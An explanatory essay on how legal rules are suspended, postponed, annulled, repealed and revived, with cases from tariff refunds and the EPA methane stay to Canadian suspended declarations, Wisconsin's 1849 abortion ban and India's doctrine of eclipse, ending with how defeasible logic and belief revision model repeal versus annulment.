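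By mid-July the system had accepted claims worth about $121.75 billion, and customs had sent $86.3 billion of refunds to the Treasury for payment, according to an order in the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Euro-Notions Florida, Inc. v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026). Another 9,837 refunds were held up because the importers had not supplied bank details. About 3,700 lawsuits were before the court, and on 17 July Eaton ordered customs to recalculate those plaintiffs' older entries as well, according to Thompson Hine's *CIT Orders CBP to Process IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026). Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase* reports that a third phase of CAPE opened on 6 October and cleared nearly 16 million more imports in just over two weeks.

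Importers with older entries who never sued are in a weaker position. On 8 October the trade court allowed *Freestyle World, Inc. v. United States*, a class action on behalf of importers. Rogelberg reports that their lawyers asked in November for an order to repay the whole class automatically, and that the government has until 9 December to respond. The government had paid out more than $115 billion by August, but thousands of importers were still waiting in November, some because of technical errors or missing paperwork.

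The government is asking a federal appeals court to rule that Eaton can't order refunds for importers who did not sue, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*. Troutman Pepper Locke warns that the two-year limit for filing a lawsuit starts to run out for some entries in February 2027.

The two sides are in effect arguing about Mitchell's point. The government holds that a judgment settles only the rights of the people who sued. Eaton treats the Supreme Court's ruling as removing the tariffs for every importer who paid them. His approach is fairer because each importer paid under the same unlawful orders. CAPE, the system American customs officials built to handle millions of entries, also weakens the usual practical objection that too many people would claim refunds. Belgium's court let the government keep the Turteltax for that reason.

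Only the "importer of record", the business or person named on the customs entry, can claim a refund through CAPE. Customs does not examine whether a contract passed the cost to someone else, according to the freight company Crane Worldwide Logistics (2026). Small firms and online shoppers whose goods came in under another company's name therefore depend on that company to claim the money and pass it on. CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs struck down* reports that some refunds are reaching consumers.

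Shoppers who paid a higher price in a store are even harder to repay. They bought under an ordinary contract with the store, which does not depend on the tariff, so the sale remains valid after the tariff is annulled. It may also be impossible to tell how much of the price was due to the tariff. If an importer passed on the full cost and now keeps its refund, it recovers the same money twice.

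## What happens while a rule is suspended?

A suspended rule produces no new effects but stays valid, so a legislature can amend or repeal it during the suspension. Maranhão and colleagues mention rental and labour laws that a government might suspend during a pandemic. What people owed under such a law before the suspension normally remains due.

### Four orders that look alike

Suppose Dana's town requires every market stall to have a fire extinguisher and fines traders who don't have one. The headline "Extinguisher rule suspended until May" could mean four things. The town may have switched the rule off for April after it had applied since January. The town may have postponed the rule's start from 1 April to 1 May. It may have exempted Dana, or all flower sellers, while everyone else still has to comply. Or a court may have found the rule unlawful but delayed the effect of its ruling until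 1 May.

Dana needs no extinguisher in April under any of the town's three orders, but does need one under the court's order, because the court has suspended its own ruling and the unlawful rule still applies. Lawyers call this a suspended declaration of invalidity, which is easy to misread as a suspension of the rule.

The town might also keep the rule in force but tell its inspectors to stop checking. Dana would still have to keep an extinguisher, and could face a fine if the inspectors started checking again.

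### The king's suspending power

Suspending a statute for everyone has the same immediate effect as repealing it, so an official who can suspend statutes can bypass the legislature. Bypassing Parliament in this way was one of the main complaints against James II, the Catholic king of England. In 1687 he suspended the penal laws against Catholics and Protestant dissenters, with no end date. He also dispensed with statutes for particular people, for instance by letting Catholics serve as army officers. The *English Bill of Rights* of 1689, passed after he fled, lists as its first charge against him that he had assumed a power of "dispensing with and suspending of laws".

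Parliament treated the suspending and dispensing powers differently. It declared in the *Bill of Rights* that the Crown may not suspend "Laws or the Execution of Laws" without Parliament's consent. Without the reference to execution, a king could have left a statute in place and ordered his officials to ignore it. But Parliament condemned the dispensing power only "as it hath been assumed and exercised of late". A separate section made future dispensations from a statute void unless the statute itself allowed them.

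Exemptions can with good reason be treated more leniently than suspensions, because a general rule can be harsh in a case nobody foresaw, and if one person is exempt, everyone else still has to obey. But the difference is one of degree, since a king who exempts everyone who asks has in practice suspended the law.

### Agencies that pause their own rules

A similar dispute arises in the United States when a new president's officials want to drop a rule they inherited. Repealing it usually takes months, because the agency must publish a proposal and consider public comments. Announcing a stay (a temporary halt) is much quicker.

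The leading case is *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A 2016 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on methane leaks required oil and gas companies to finish their first inspections by 3 June 2017. On 5 June the agency, now under a new head, published a 90-day stay of this requirement and some others, backdated to 2 June. Less than two weeks later it proposed to extend the stay for two years.

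The EPA argued that the court had no power to review the stay, and that agencies have "inherent authority" to pause a rule briefly while they reconsider it. The majority rejected both arguments. It held that the court could review the stay because delaying a rule's effective date is "tantamount to amending or revoking a rule". Judge Brown dissented, arguing that the consequences are obvious only when an agency forces companies to comply. The majority replied that this was like saying that incurring a debt has legal consequences but forgiving one does not.

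The majority held that agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. The Clean Air Act allowed a stay of up to three months, but only if someone had an important objection that they could not practicably have raised during the comment period. The majority found that the industry groups did not meet this condition, so it set the stay aside.

The judges therefore treated even a 90-day stay as a change to the rule, because it changed companies' obligations. The comparison with a debt fits especially well because the agency backdated the stay. A company that had missed the deadline was in breach on 3 June, and two days later the agency cancelled that breach. An ordinary repeal with a savings clause would have preserved the liability, so this short stay altered the rule's past effects more than a repeal normally does.

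Agencies have also relied on section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how they make rules. Section 705 lets an agency postpone the effective date of its own action while a court reviews it, if the agency finds that "justice so requires" (quoted by the law firm Bracewell in *DC Circuit Vacates EPA’s Initial Stay of Methane Rule Requirements*). In *California v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Bureau had used section 705 to postpone upcoming compliance dates in a rule about wasted gas that was already in effect. A federal court in California held that a compliance date is not an effective date, and that the Bureau could not postpone an effective date that had already passed.

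It is sensible to treat postponing a rule before it takes effect differently from staying it afterwards. Before a rule takes effect, a postponement keeps things as they are while the court decides. Afterwards, some companies may have spent money on complying, and a stay gives an advantage to competitors that waited.

### Postponing the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also had some duties that were not yet due. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties on "high-risk" AI systems were to apply later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates:

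| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

EU lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that lawmakers fast-tracked the amendment to take effect before the original August deadline, which it did on 27 July, six days early. If it had taken effect a week later, developers would already have been under the duties for a day, and the change would have been a suspension with past breaches to deal with.

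The European Parliament and the Council had the authority to amend the AI Act because they had passed it. Their amendment postponed only part of the Act and added new bans that have applied since 2 December 2026.

The postponement will still have some permanent effects. The high-risk duties generally don't cover a system that was on the market before they begin to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. This exception also covers new copies of the same model. Suppose a company first sells a recruitment tool in March 2027. Under the original date, 16 months before the new one, the tool would have had to meet the duties from the start. Now the company can keep selling it after December 2027 without meeting them, for as long as the design stays much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

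### Canada's delayed rulings

Canadian judges sometimes delay the effect of a declaration that a statute is unconstitutional, to give the legislature time to replace it. The Supreme Court of Canada first did this in 1985, after finding nearly all of Manitoba's statutes invalid because the province had enacted them only in English. If the ruling had taken effect immediately, Manitoba would have had almost no valid legislation.

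The practice is hard to reconcile with the text of the Canadian constitution, under which an inconsistent law is "of no force or effect". The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Suspended declaration* (2019) calls the courts' legal authority for it unclear. The court defends it by arguing that judges must also consider other constitutional principles, such as the public's entitlement to the benefit of legislation. This argument is convincing for Manitoba, where the alternative was a legal vacuum, but less convincing where the government just wants more time.

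In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. G* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada set stricter conditions. In 2002, G was found not criminally responsible, because of a mental disorder, on two charges of sexually assaulting his then wife. Wang explains in *Asper Centre Intervention Influences SCC on Suspended Declarations* that some people with convictions could be removed from the sex offender registries after ten years. Ontario's law did not offer this to people in G's position, even those who had received an absolute discharge.

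The court found this discriminatory. It upheld a 12-month delay of the declaration but exempted G. *2020 SCC 38*, a page by the Asper Centre, which intervened in the case, describes this as a balance between public safety and G's right to benefit from winning. Other people in the same position had to wait, much like Austrian taxpayers who were not part of the original case. Under *G*, a government that wants a delay must show that a compelling public interest outweighs the continuing breach of rights, and the delay must last no longer than necessary.

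### Invalid from the start, or only from the end of the delay?

In *R v Albashir* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada considered what happens to past conduct once a delay ends, a question *G* had not settled. In *Canada v Bedford* (December 2013), the court had struck down the offence of living on the earnings of sex work. The offence was meant for exploitative pimps, but it also covered drivers and bodyguards who made sex workers safer. The court delayed its declaration for a year, and Parliament replaced the offence two weeks before the delay ended.

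Tamim Albashir and Kasra Mohsenipour ran an abusive escort business during that year. Prosecutors charged them about two years after the delay had ended, and each court gave a different answer:

- The trial judge quashed these charges. He reasoned that once the delay was over, the offence had always been unconstitutional.
- The Court of Appeal convicted the men. It held that the declaration had never taken effect, because Parliament had replaced the offence in time.
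- The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by seven votes to two. The majority held that the declaration did take effect, but only from the end of the delay.

The majority presumed that declarations of invalidity are retroactive, even when a court delays them, unless retroactivity would defeat the purpose of the delay. In *Bedford*, the purpose was to keep protecting sex workers while Parliament wrote a new law. If the declaration had struck down the offence retroactively, pimps would have escaped punishment for anything they did during the year-long delay unless their trials had finished before it ended.

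The majority cited *R v Brydges* (1990), in which the court gave police 30 days to print new cards telling detainees about legal aid. It would have made no sense to let officers use the old cards for a month and then rule that they had breached the rights of everyone they detained. But the Manitoba declaration was retroactive despite the delay.

The two dissenting judges agreed that a retroactive ruling makes a delay nearly useless in criminal law, because trials take so long. But they thought a court that doesn't want its ruling to be retroactive must say so clearly at the time, since nobody should be convicted under an unconstitutional law. They were right that the court in *Bedford* could have avoided the dispute with one sentence. The majority also told courts to be explicit in future.

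Albashir and Mohsenipour still had little to complain about. The offence was in the criminal code when they acted, and *Bedford* had confirmed that the state may punish exploitation. A bodyguard charged for work done in the same year would have a much stronger complaint. The majority said he could ask a judge for a personal remedy, such as halting the prosecution. That should prevent a wrongful conviction, but he would first have to be prosecuted under a law that the country's highest court had already found unconstitutional.

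### What people owe afterwards

Suppose Dana had no extinguisher in April and an inspector finds out in May. The table shows the usual result under each kind of order.

| Order covering April | Did Dana need an extinguisher in April? | Can the town fine Dana in May? |
|---|---|---|
| Town suspends the rule | No | No |
| Town suspends only the inspections | Yes | Yes, unless it has also waived the fines |
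| Town postpones the rule to 1 May | No | No |
| Town exempts Dana | No | No, but it can fine other traders |
| Court delays its ruling, which applies only from 1 May | Yes | Yes |
| Court delays its ruling, which then applies from the start | Yes | No |

In the last row, the town can enforce the rule throughout April, but in May the rule is treated as never having been valid. As under *Kay v Goodwin*, this favours traders whose cases take longer to finish.

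If the town suspends stall rents for April, Dana may owe nothing for that month, or she may owe the whole month's rent on 1 May. It depends on whether the order stopped the rent from building up or only stopped the town from collecting it.

A court may also find a suspension unlawful. After the D.C. Circuit set aside the methane stay, Bracewell told its clients that the requirements were back in effect as of 3 July, the date of the ruling. The court soon recalled its order for a time, according to Jackson Kelly's *DC Circuit Temporarily Recalls Its Mandate in Seesaw Battle*. If the stay had counted as void from the beginning, companies that relied on the agency's notice would have been in breach since 3 June. Penalising them for that month would be unfair, though the case for leniency is weaker for companies that had lobbied for the stay.

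### When does a suspension amount to a repeal?

A simple test is whether the rule will return without further action. If it returns on a set date or after a set event, the order is a suspension. If it stays out of force until someone decides to restore it, the order works like a repeal, and the authority should have to follow the repeal procedure. Otherwise an agency could avoid public comment by leaving out the end date.

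Repeated extensions can have the same effect, so each one should need its own justification. When Canada's government needed more than the original 12 months to replace the ban on assisted dying, it had to go back to the Supreme Court. The court extended the delay but let people seek exemptions in the meantime.

Even an indefinite suspension differs from repeal, because whoever imposed it can usually lift it alone. The dissenters who worshipped openly after 1687 were safe only while James II kept the penal laws suspended. If Parliament had repealed those laws, the king would have needed a new statute to punish the dissenters.

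## Does an old rule come back when its removal is undone?

A suspended rule returns when the suspension ends. The result is less clear when a legislature or court removes a rule that repealed an earlier one. Suppose Dana's town banned all street trading, then adopted a licence rule that repealed the ban and let people trade if they paid 100 euros. On 1 April the licence rule is removed. The town may have wanted neither possible result: if the ban comes back, nobody may trade, and if it doesn't, anyone may trade without paying.

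### Deleting a rule or overriding it

Whether the ban comes back depends on whether the licence rule deleted it or only overrode it. If the licence rule deleted the ban, the ban no longer exists, and the town would have to pass it again. If the licence rule only overrode the ban, the ban remained one of the town's rules, but officials had to apply the licence rule instead. Once the licence rule is gone, they no longer have a reason to set the ban aside.

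Expressly repealing a provision normally deletes it, whereas enacting a conflicting rule may only override the old one. Carpentier (2020), in *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts*, argues that such a conflict affects only which rule judges apply, so the older rule stays in the legal system. Part of his evidence is that the older rule applies again, without any further act, if Parliament repeals the later one. By contrast, lawyers commonly accept that repealing an express repeal does not bring back the original rule. If the conflict had deleted the older rule, we would have to assume that Parliament re-enacted it without saying so.

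This argument is somewhat circular, because a judge who thinks the conflict deleted the older rule will also deny that the rule returns. Kelsen's later work suggests the same view of conflict. As Carpentier reads him, Kelsen thought that a conflict between two rules ends only when one of them loses its validity.

Kelsen's 1962 essay *Derogation* (Kelsen 1973) treats repeal as a distinct function of rules. Other rules command, permit or authorise conduct, but a repealing rule concerns only the validity of another rule and creates a "non-ought". Repealing a ban on street trading, for example, does not oblige anyone to trade. On this view, a repealing rule has had its whole effect once the older rule loses its validity, so removing the repealing rule afterwards would not seem to bring the older rule back.

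In his Gifford Lectures, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished cancelling a rule by dissolving it from cancelling it by creating a new rule. He thought it pointless to ask which concept of cancellation is right, but worth asking which one a given legal system uses and what follows from that. Legislatures have settled much of the question by statute.

### When a legislature repeals the repeal

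English judges once held that repealing a repealing statute revived the original, even if Parliament did not say so, which is the opposite of the modern rule. William Blackstone set out this common-law rule in the 1760s. It fits well with *Kay v Goodwin*, because if a repealed statute is treated as though Parliament had never passed it, it could not have repealed anything.

Section 15 of the *Interpretation Act 1978* reverses this. When an Act repeals a repealing enactment, the older enactment stays repealed "unless words are added reviving it". The U.S. Code's *Repeal of repealing act* (2024) also requires Congress to provide for revival expressly.

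Leaving the old rule dead is a sensible default when a legislature repeals the rule that replaced it. A parliament that repeals the licence rule can see that it once replaced a ban, and can restore the ban with one more sentence. Under the common-law rule, drafters clearing out old statutes would have to trace what each one had repealed, in case they revived a law from an earlier century.

When one Act replaces another, an accidental gap is unlikely because section 17 of the *Interpretation Act 1978* keeps the old provisions in force until the new ones start.

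The UK Parliament has also undone a repeal retroactively. A 1978 Act repealed a statute from the reign of George III that divided up Enfield Chase, a former royal hunting ground near London. Parliament later declared that the 1978 Act should be treated as never having repealed that statute. This in effect annulled the repeal, so Parliament added that the change would not make anyone liable for anything done between the repeal and the declaration.

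### When a court annuls the repealing rule

Repealing the licence rule normally leaves its past effects in place, including the end of the ban. Annulling the licence rule from the start cancels that effect. The ban returns even if the licence rule had deleted it, because in law the deletion never happened.

Article 282 of the Portuguese constitution follows this reasoning. When the Constitutional Court declares a rule unconstitutional with general effect, the declaration normally applies from the day the rule came into force and restores whatever the rule had repealed.

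The reasoning doesn't work in Austria, where an annulment normally applies only to the future. Kelsen (1942), in *Judicial Review of Legislation*, gives the example of a statute that bans making and selling certain radio sets. If no earlier law covered the subject, annulling the ban restores people's freedom to make and sell the sets. But suppose the statute had replaced an older ban with much milder penalties. The older ban ended when the newer one replaced it, and an annulment for the future does not change that. The court would therefore legalise the radio sets altogether, which may go far beyond what protecting the constitution requires.

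Kelsen concluded that the older law can return only if the constitution expressly provides for it, as Austria's does. Under Article 140, as translated in Constitute Project's *Austria 1920 (reinst. 1945, rev. 2013)*, the provisions that the annulled statute had repealed become effective again on the day the annulment takes effect, unless the court decides otherwise. The official notice must announce whether any old provisions are returning, and which ones. Kelsen accepted that this gives the court a larger role, because it makes positive law when it restores an old statute, rather than acting only as a "negative" legislator by annulling one.

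Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, held in *RS Vwgh 1996/2/27 96/05/0017* (1996) that annulling an amendment to a regulation does not bring back the earlier text. The court noted that the constitution provides for revival when the Constitutional Court annuls a statute, but had no similar provision for regulations.

Kelsen also saw a difficulty for American judges who reject the theory that an unconstitutional statute was void from the start. If the statute was valid until the court ruled, it had already ended the older statute it replaced. A judge who refuses to apply the newer statute then has no older one to apply instead.

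The date of revival matters most when the old rule is a prohibition. Suppose a court annuls the town's licence rule from the start and the ban on street trading returns. Dana, who traded in March with a licence, then seems to have broken a ban that nobody thought was in force. Punishing Dana would be unfair, and Portugal's constitution lets the court limit the effects of its ruling to protect legal certainty or fairness. In Austria the problem hardly arises, because the ban would return only when the annulment took effect, and the licence rule would normally still govern what happened in March.

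Suspending the licence rule would normally leave the ban repealed, because the repeal has already happened. A court that wants the older rule back must order its return. Croatia's Constitutional Court did this when it suspended a 2014 family statute and restored the 2003 one, although critics saw no clear legal basis for the order.

### The return of old abortion bans

A rule can also come back after a court reverses itself. When American judges refuse to enforce a statute, its text stays on the books, as Mitchell emphasises, so it can return without a new vote. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade* made many state abortion bans unenforceable in this way. The court overruled *Roe* in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Some states had "trigger laws" written to take effect if *Roe* were overruled, while others had only their statutes from before 1973.

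A Wisconsin statute dating from 1849 made it a crime to destroy "the life of an unborn child", except in an abortion needed to save the mother's life. After *Dobbs*, providers stopped offering abortions because they feared prosecutors might enforce the statute, according to Newser's *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2025). The state's attorney general, Josh Kaul, asked the courts to declare that the statute did not ban abortion.

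The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled for him by four votes to three in *Kaul v. Urmanski* (2025), holding that the legislature had repealed the ban by implication over the previous 50 years. The majority relied on the principle that new legislation can replace an old statute by covering its whole subject. Wisconsin had passed laws on who may perform an abortion, where, when and after what waiting period. It had also banned abortions after viability, when a fetus could survive outside the womb, and later those after 20 weeks.

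These laws fit badly with a near-total ban. A doctor could face a more serious charge and a heavier penalty for an early abortion under the 1849 statute than for a late one under the newer laws. The legislature had also allowed public funding for abortions after rape or incest if someone had reported the crime to the police. The majority reasoned that, if the old ban still applied, the state had authorised public funding for illegal abortions.

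Justice Hagedorn argued in dissent that the newer bans were narrow because *Roe* allowed nothing broader. In 1985 legislators considered expressly repealing the old ban but did not. Legislative staff wrote in a memo the next year that legislators had "retained" it. The majority replied that in 1985 legislators had also considered a clause saying that the new statute did not repeal the old one, and had left it out.

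Implied repeal depends on what the legislature intended, and Hagedorn's explanation of that is strong. It even covers the public funding, since nobody could prosecute those abortions while *Roe* stood. But the majority's reading makes better sense of how the statutes fit together now that *Roe* is gone. Another dissenter, Justice Ziegler, accused the majority of usurping the legislature's role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But enforcing the ban would also have changed what people in Wisconsin could do, without a vote by any current legislator.

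Legislators can prevent such disputes by stating what should happen to a dormant law. When Arizona's legislature passed a 15-week limit on abortion, it specified that the new law did not repeal the state's older, stricter ban. The Arizona Supreme Court therefore held in 2024 that the older ban had survived. The legislature voted to repeal that ban within a month of the ruling.

*Kaul* leaves open what would happen if Wisconsin repealed its newer abortion laws. If those laws deleted the 1849 ban as it applies to abortion, the ban would not come back, but if they only overrode it, as Carpentier's account of conflicting rules suggests, it could return again.

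### India's doctrine of eclipse

Indian judges call this kind of dormancy the doctrine of eclipse. The constitution of 1950 declares earlier laws "void" so far as they conflict with fundamental rights. LawBhoomi's *Bhikaji Narain Dhakras v State of Madhya Pradesh (1955)* summarises the leading case, which concerned a 1947 statute on motor transport. The Supreme Court held that the conflict made the statute inapplicable but that it remained in existence, so it could apply again once a constitutional amendment removed the conflict.

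The name comes from the idea that a fundamental right casts a shadow on the law. According to an opinion in the Supreme Court of India's *Deep Chand v. The State Of Uttar Pradesh*, the shadow may cover only some people. If a right belongs only to citizens, a law that violates it still binds non-citizens. When an amendment removes the shadow, the law applies to citizens again without re-enactment. That the law binds non-citizens throughout is good evidence that the constitution overrides such a law rather than deleting it, because a deleted law could not bind anyone.

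According to Juris Centre's *Constitutional Doctrine of Eclipse* (2023), the doctrine does not cover laws made after the constitution took effect, which are invalid from the beginning if they violate fundamental rights. The opinion with the shadow image would have included them. The two groups can be separated because no fundamental rights limited the legislature before 1950, so the laws it made then were valid and only later conflicted with those rights. A legislature today has no power to make a law that violates the constitution, and removing the conflict later does not mean that anyone has validly enacted the law. Barroso's *Sobre o problema da inconstitucionalidade pretérita post-constitucional* (2014) describes a similar disagreement among Portuguese scholars over whether amending the constitution can cure a law that violated it when the legislature passed it.

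Indian judges have used the doctrine more widely. Juris Centre applies it to the offence of attempted suicide, which became enforceable again after the Supreme Court reversed a ruling against it, much as American abortion bans did after *Dobbs*. In 1984 the Supreme Court of India applied the doctrine to a court decree. The judges held that even if a 1972 Act barred enforcement of the decree, the decree would become enforceable again once that bar was gone.

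### Should revival be automatic?

The best argument for automatic revival is that having no rule can be worse than having the old one. In Kelsen's example, the older parliament wanted a mild ban on the radio sets and the newer one wanted a severe ban, so neither wanted people to sell them freely. Having no rule is especially harmful when the old rule protected people, as food-safety rules do.

However, revival may bring back a rule that nobody now supports. The legislature had a reason to replace it. The old rule may also depend on offices that no longer exist or have the same constitutional defect as its replacement, and people may not know that it is back. Austria deals with these problems fairly well, because its court can refuse revival and the official notice must list the returning provisions.

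The case for revival also weakens with time. If a court annuls a rule after two years, people still remember the one it replaced, and officials probably know how to apply it. When the Supreme Court overruled *Roe*, courts had treated bans like Wisconsin's as unenforceable for almost half a century. Doctors and patients had planned under other rules, so the ban's return would have affected them much as a new statute would.

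The default matters most when a legislature is too divided to act. If an old ban returns automatically, its opponents need a majority to repeal it; otherwise, its supporters need a majority to pass it again. For criminal bans, it seems fairer to put this burden on the supporters, because the state should not punish people under a rule that has had no recent vote. Supporters can fairly object that a court, not the voters, took the ban out of use. This objection is strongest soon after the court's first ruling, when the legislature that passed the ban may still want it.

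The table shows the usual result for an older rule when an authority removes whatever had displaced it.

| What the authority does | Does the older rule return by default? |
|---|---|
| Legislature repeals an Act that had expressly repealed the older rule | No in Britain and under US federal law; yes under the old common-law rule |
| Legislature repeals an Act that had only conflicted with the older rule | Yes if the Act merely overrode the rule, as Carpentier argues; no if it deleted the rule |
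| Court annuls the repealing rule from the start (Portugal) | Yes, from the day the annulled rule came into force |
| Court annuls a repealing statute for the future (Austria) | Yes, from the day the annulment takes effect |
| Court annuls an amendment to a regulation (Austria, 1996 ruling) | No |
| Authority suspends the repealing rule | Normally no, unless the order restores the older rule |
| Court overrules a decision that had made the older rule unenforceable (United States) | Yes, unless the legislature has repealed it in the meantime |
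| Constitutional amendment removes a conflict with fundamental rights (India) | Yes for laws older than the constitution; no for later ones |

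## Why does deleting a rule from a rule set fail to capture the difference?

The simplest way for a program to represent the law is as a set of rules. Enacting a rule adds it to the set, and removing a rule deletes it. Annulling a rule and repealing it therefore leave the same set, even though their legal consequences differ.

The difference can be large, as with an Italian statute of July 2008 that suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister and three other office-holders during their terms. Under the penal code, the time limit for prosecuting a crime stops running during such a suspension. Tamargo and colleagues imagine a prime minister accused of taking bribes at the beginning of 2006, and suppose that the statute is removed on 1 January 2011. If parliament repeals it, only two and a half years count towards the time limit, which still stopped running in July 2008. If the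 Constitutional Court annuls it, all five years count, because the time limit is treated as never having stopped. A program that only deletes the statute cannot determine which answer is correct.

In the first part of their 2008 paper, Governatori and Rotolo tried several ways around this problem. They left time out of the model to see whether general methods for changing a set of rules would be enough, but found none of these approaches satisfactory.

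### Rules with exceptions

Governatori and Rotolo worked in defeasible logic, a formal system for rules that have exceptions. A conclusion is defeasible if more information can overturn it. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) describes the logic's five elements, shown here with examples from Dana's market.

| Element | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
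| Fact | Holds without question in the case at hand | Dana has paid 100 euros |
| Strict rule | Its conclusion always follows if its conditions certainly hold | Every flower seller is a trader |
| Defeasible rule | Its conclusion normally follows, unless there is a good enough reason against it | Anyone who pays 100 euros has a market licence |
| Defeater | Blocks a conclusion without establishing the opposite | If a payment may be fraudulent, the payer might not have a licence |
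| Priority | Settles which of two conflicting rules prevails | The rule that banned traders have no licence prevails over the licence rule |

To prove that Dana has a licence, we first need a rule with that conclusion whose conditions we can already prove. Every rule against that conclusion, including defeaters, must then fail, either because we can show that one of its conditions is unprovable or because a stronger applicable rule, not necessarily the one we started with, supports the licence. The opposite conclusion must also not follow from facts and strict rules alone. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, we can prove neither conclusion.

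Priorities between rules often come from legal principles, such as the principle that a higher law prevails over a lower one. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues give the example of Charlie, an Italian's son who wants to join the Italian army under a 1992 law. The army turns him down because of an article of the constitution, which is the higher law. Charlie's lawyer replies that the 1992 law should prevail because it is more specific. The army and the lawyer agree on the facts and the rules, and disagree only about which rule has priority.

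### Belief revision

Belief revision is the study of how to change a body of beliefs without giving up more than necessary. Its standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked together on changes in legal codes, so law was one of the theory's original subjects.

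AGM has three operations. Expansion adds a sentence, revision adds one while keeping the whole consistent, and contraction takes one out. Contraction is the natural candidate for removing a rule. It has to remove enough that the unwanted sentence no longer follows from the rest, and there may be more than one way to do that. Maranhão and colleagues give the example of two Brazilian rules, one making Brasília the capital and the other placing the federal administration in the capital. If a new rule moves the administration to Rio de Janeiro, at least one of the old rules must be removed, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

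The theory also sets conditions, called postulates, on each operation, one of which is that a contraction must not produce new conclusions. This can't always hold for rules with exceptions. Suppose one rule lets traders open on Sundays, another forbids flower sellers to do so, and neither has priority. If a program drops the conclusion that Dana is a flower seller, it can then conclude that Dana may open on Sundays.

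### Taking out the conclusions

The original AGM theory works on everything that follows from a set of beliefs, so Governatori and Rotolo first tried contracting the set of conclusions. Their example has one fact, A, and three defeasible rules: A ⇒ B, B ⇒ C and A ⇒ C. We can read A as "Dana has paid 100 euros", B as "Dana has a licence" and C as "Dana may rent a stall". Under the third rule, anyone who has paid may rent a stall, with or without a licence.

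Suppose first that the only rules are A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C, and a court annuls A ⇒ B. If the program removes only B from the conclusions, C remains, and Dana keeps the right to a stall although nothing supports it any more. The program must also remove whatever follows from B. To find this, it treats B as the only fact and works out the consequences, B and C. Removing both leaves only A, which is correct.

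With the third rule, the same calculation gives the wrong answer. C still follows from B, so the program subtracts it again, although A ⇒ C supports it independently. Dana loses a right that would exist without the annulled rule. A list of conclusions doesn't record which rules produced each one, so the program can't detect that C had a second source.

The method also has to build a new set of rules from the remaining conclusions, which it does by turning each one into a rule without conditions. In Dana's case, the whole legal system shrinks to a single rule, that Dana has paid 100 euros. Governatori and Rotolo give a more worrying example, in which correcting the evidence in one case changes the tax law. A rule applies the top rate to high incomes, and Nino has a high income. If we contract the conclusion that Nino's income is high, the remaining rule applies the top rate regardless of income.

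The basic contraction behind this method satisfies all the AGM postulates, so an operation can satisfy them and still be a poor model of legal change. Maranhão and colleagues add that two sets of rules can have the same conclusions today but different ones after the same amendment. Suppose two towns let adults rent stalls and define an adult as anyone aged 18 or over. The second town also has a separate rule that anyone aged 18 or over may rent a stall. If both towns raise the age of adulthood to 21, a 19-year-old can no longer rent a stall in the first town but still can in the second.

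### Blocking the rule

A better method leaves the facts alone and changes the law only by adding rules and priorities. To annul A ⇒ B, the program adds a defeater against B. The simplest version is too strong because no rule for B can overcome the defeater. If the town also gave licences to veterans, a veteran would lose that licence too. Governatori and Rotolo therefore let the defeater prevail over only the annulled rule, and every other rule for B prevail over the defeater.

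This gives the right conclusions for annulment. B no longer follows from Dana's payment, and neither does C if it depended on B, but C still follows if A ⇒ C supports it. Governatori and Rotolo object that the annulled rule is still in the set, whereas annulment removes a rule from the legal system.

A program that only has to say whether Dana has a licence gives the correct answer, but the objection matters when the law changes again. If someone later deletes the defeater, the licence rule operates again without anyone enacting it again. A suspended rule behaves the same way, although a defeater without dates also blocks effects from before the suspension. Governatori and Rotolo consider the method suitable for exceptions, where the original rule remains.

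When the rule that made the tenant a "needy person" entitled to free council housing is repealed, the program blocks that status, adds a substitute status, and copies every existing rule about needy people so that it also applies to the substitute. The tenant keeps the house under the copied rule, but doesn't qualify for medical aid under a later rule that mentions only the original status.

The construction therefore suits jurists who want to end the old status but keep the housing. It doesn't suit an ordinary repeal, which should leave Dana's licence intact, because it always blocks the rule's direct effect. The rule that creates the substitute status has no conditions, so the program must add it only for people who met the old definition. Otherwise, someone who was never needy would get a free house.

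### Deleting the rule

Deleting A ⇒ B and leaving everything else as it is works well for annulment. B disappears, and C disappears with it unless another rule supports C.

Deletion fails for repeal because B and C disappear in the same way. Dana had a licence in March and should keep it in April, but the program recomputes every conclusion from the current rules. Those rules contain no record of what followed from the deleted one, so Dana is in the same position as a newcomer who pays in April.

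The lack of dates causes a similar error if the town enacts the rule again in May. The rule set is then the same as it was in March, and Dana's payment is still among the facts, so it follows that Dana has a licence, even if a court annulled the first rule. In a real town, the new rule would normally cover only payments made after it took effect.

### Restoring what the rule produced

Governatori and Rotolo then combined deletion with expansion. The program deletes the rule, finds the conclusions that depended on it, and adds back those that should survive. It restores both the licence and the right to a stall after an ordinary repeal, nothing after an annulment, and only the effects that were not blocked after a repeal that blocks some past effects.

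This separates annulment from repeal, but only because someone has to supply a list of effects to restore, which serves as a savings clause. The restored conclusions also no longer depend on their original grounds. If Dana's payment later turns out to have failed, the licence remains, because the program has added it as a rule without conditions.

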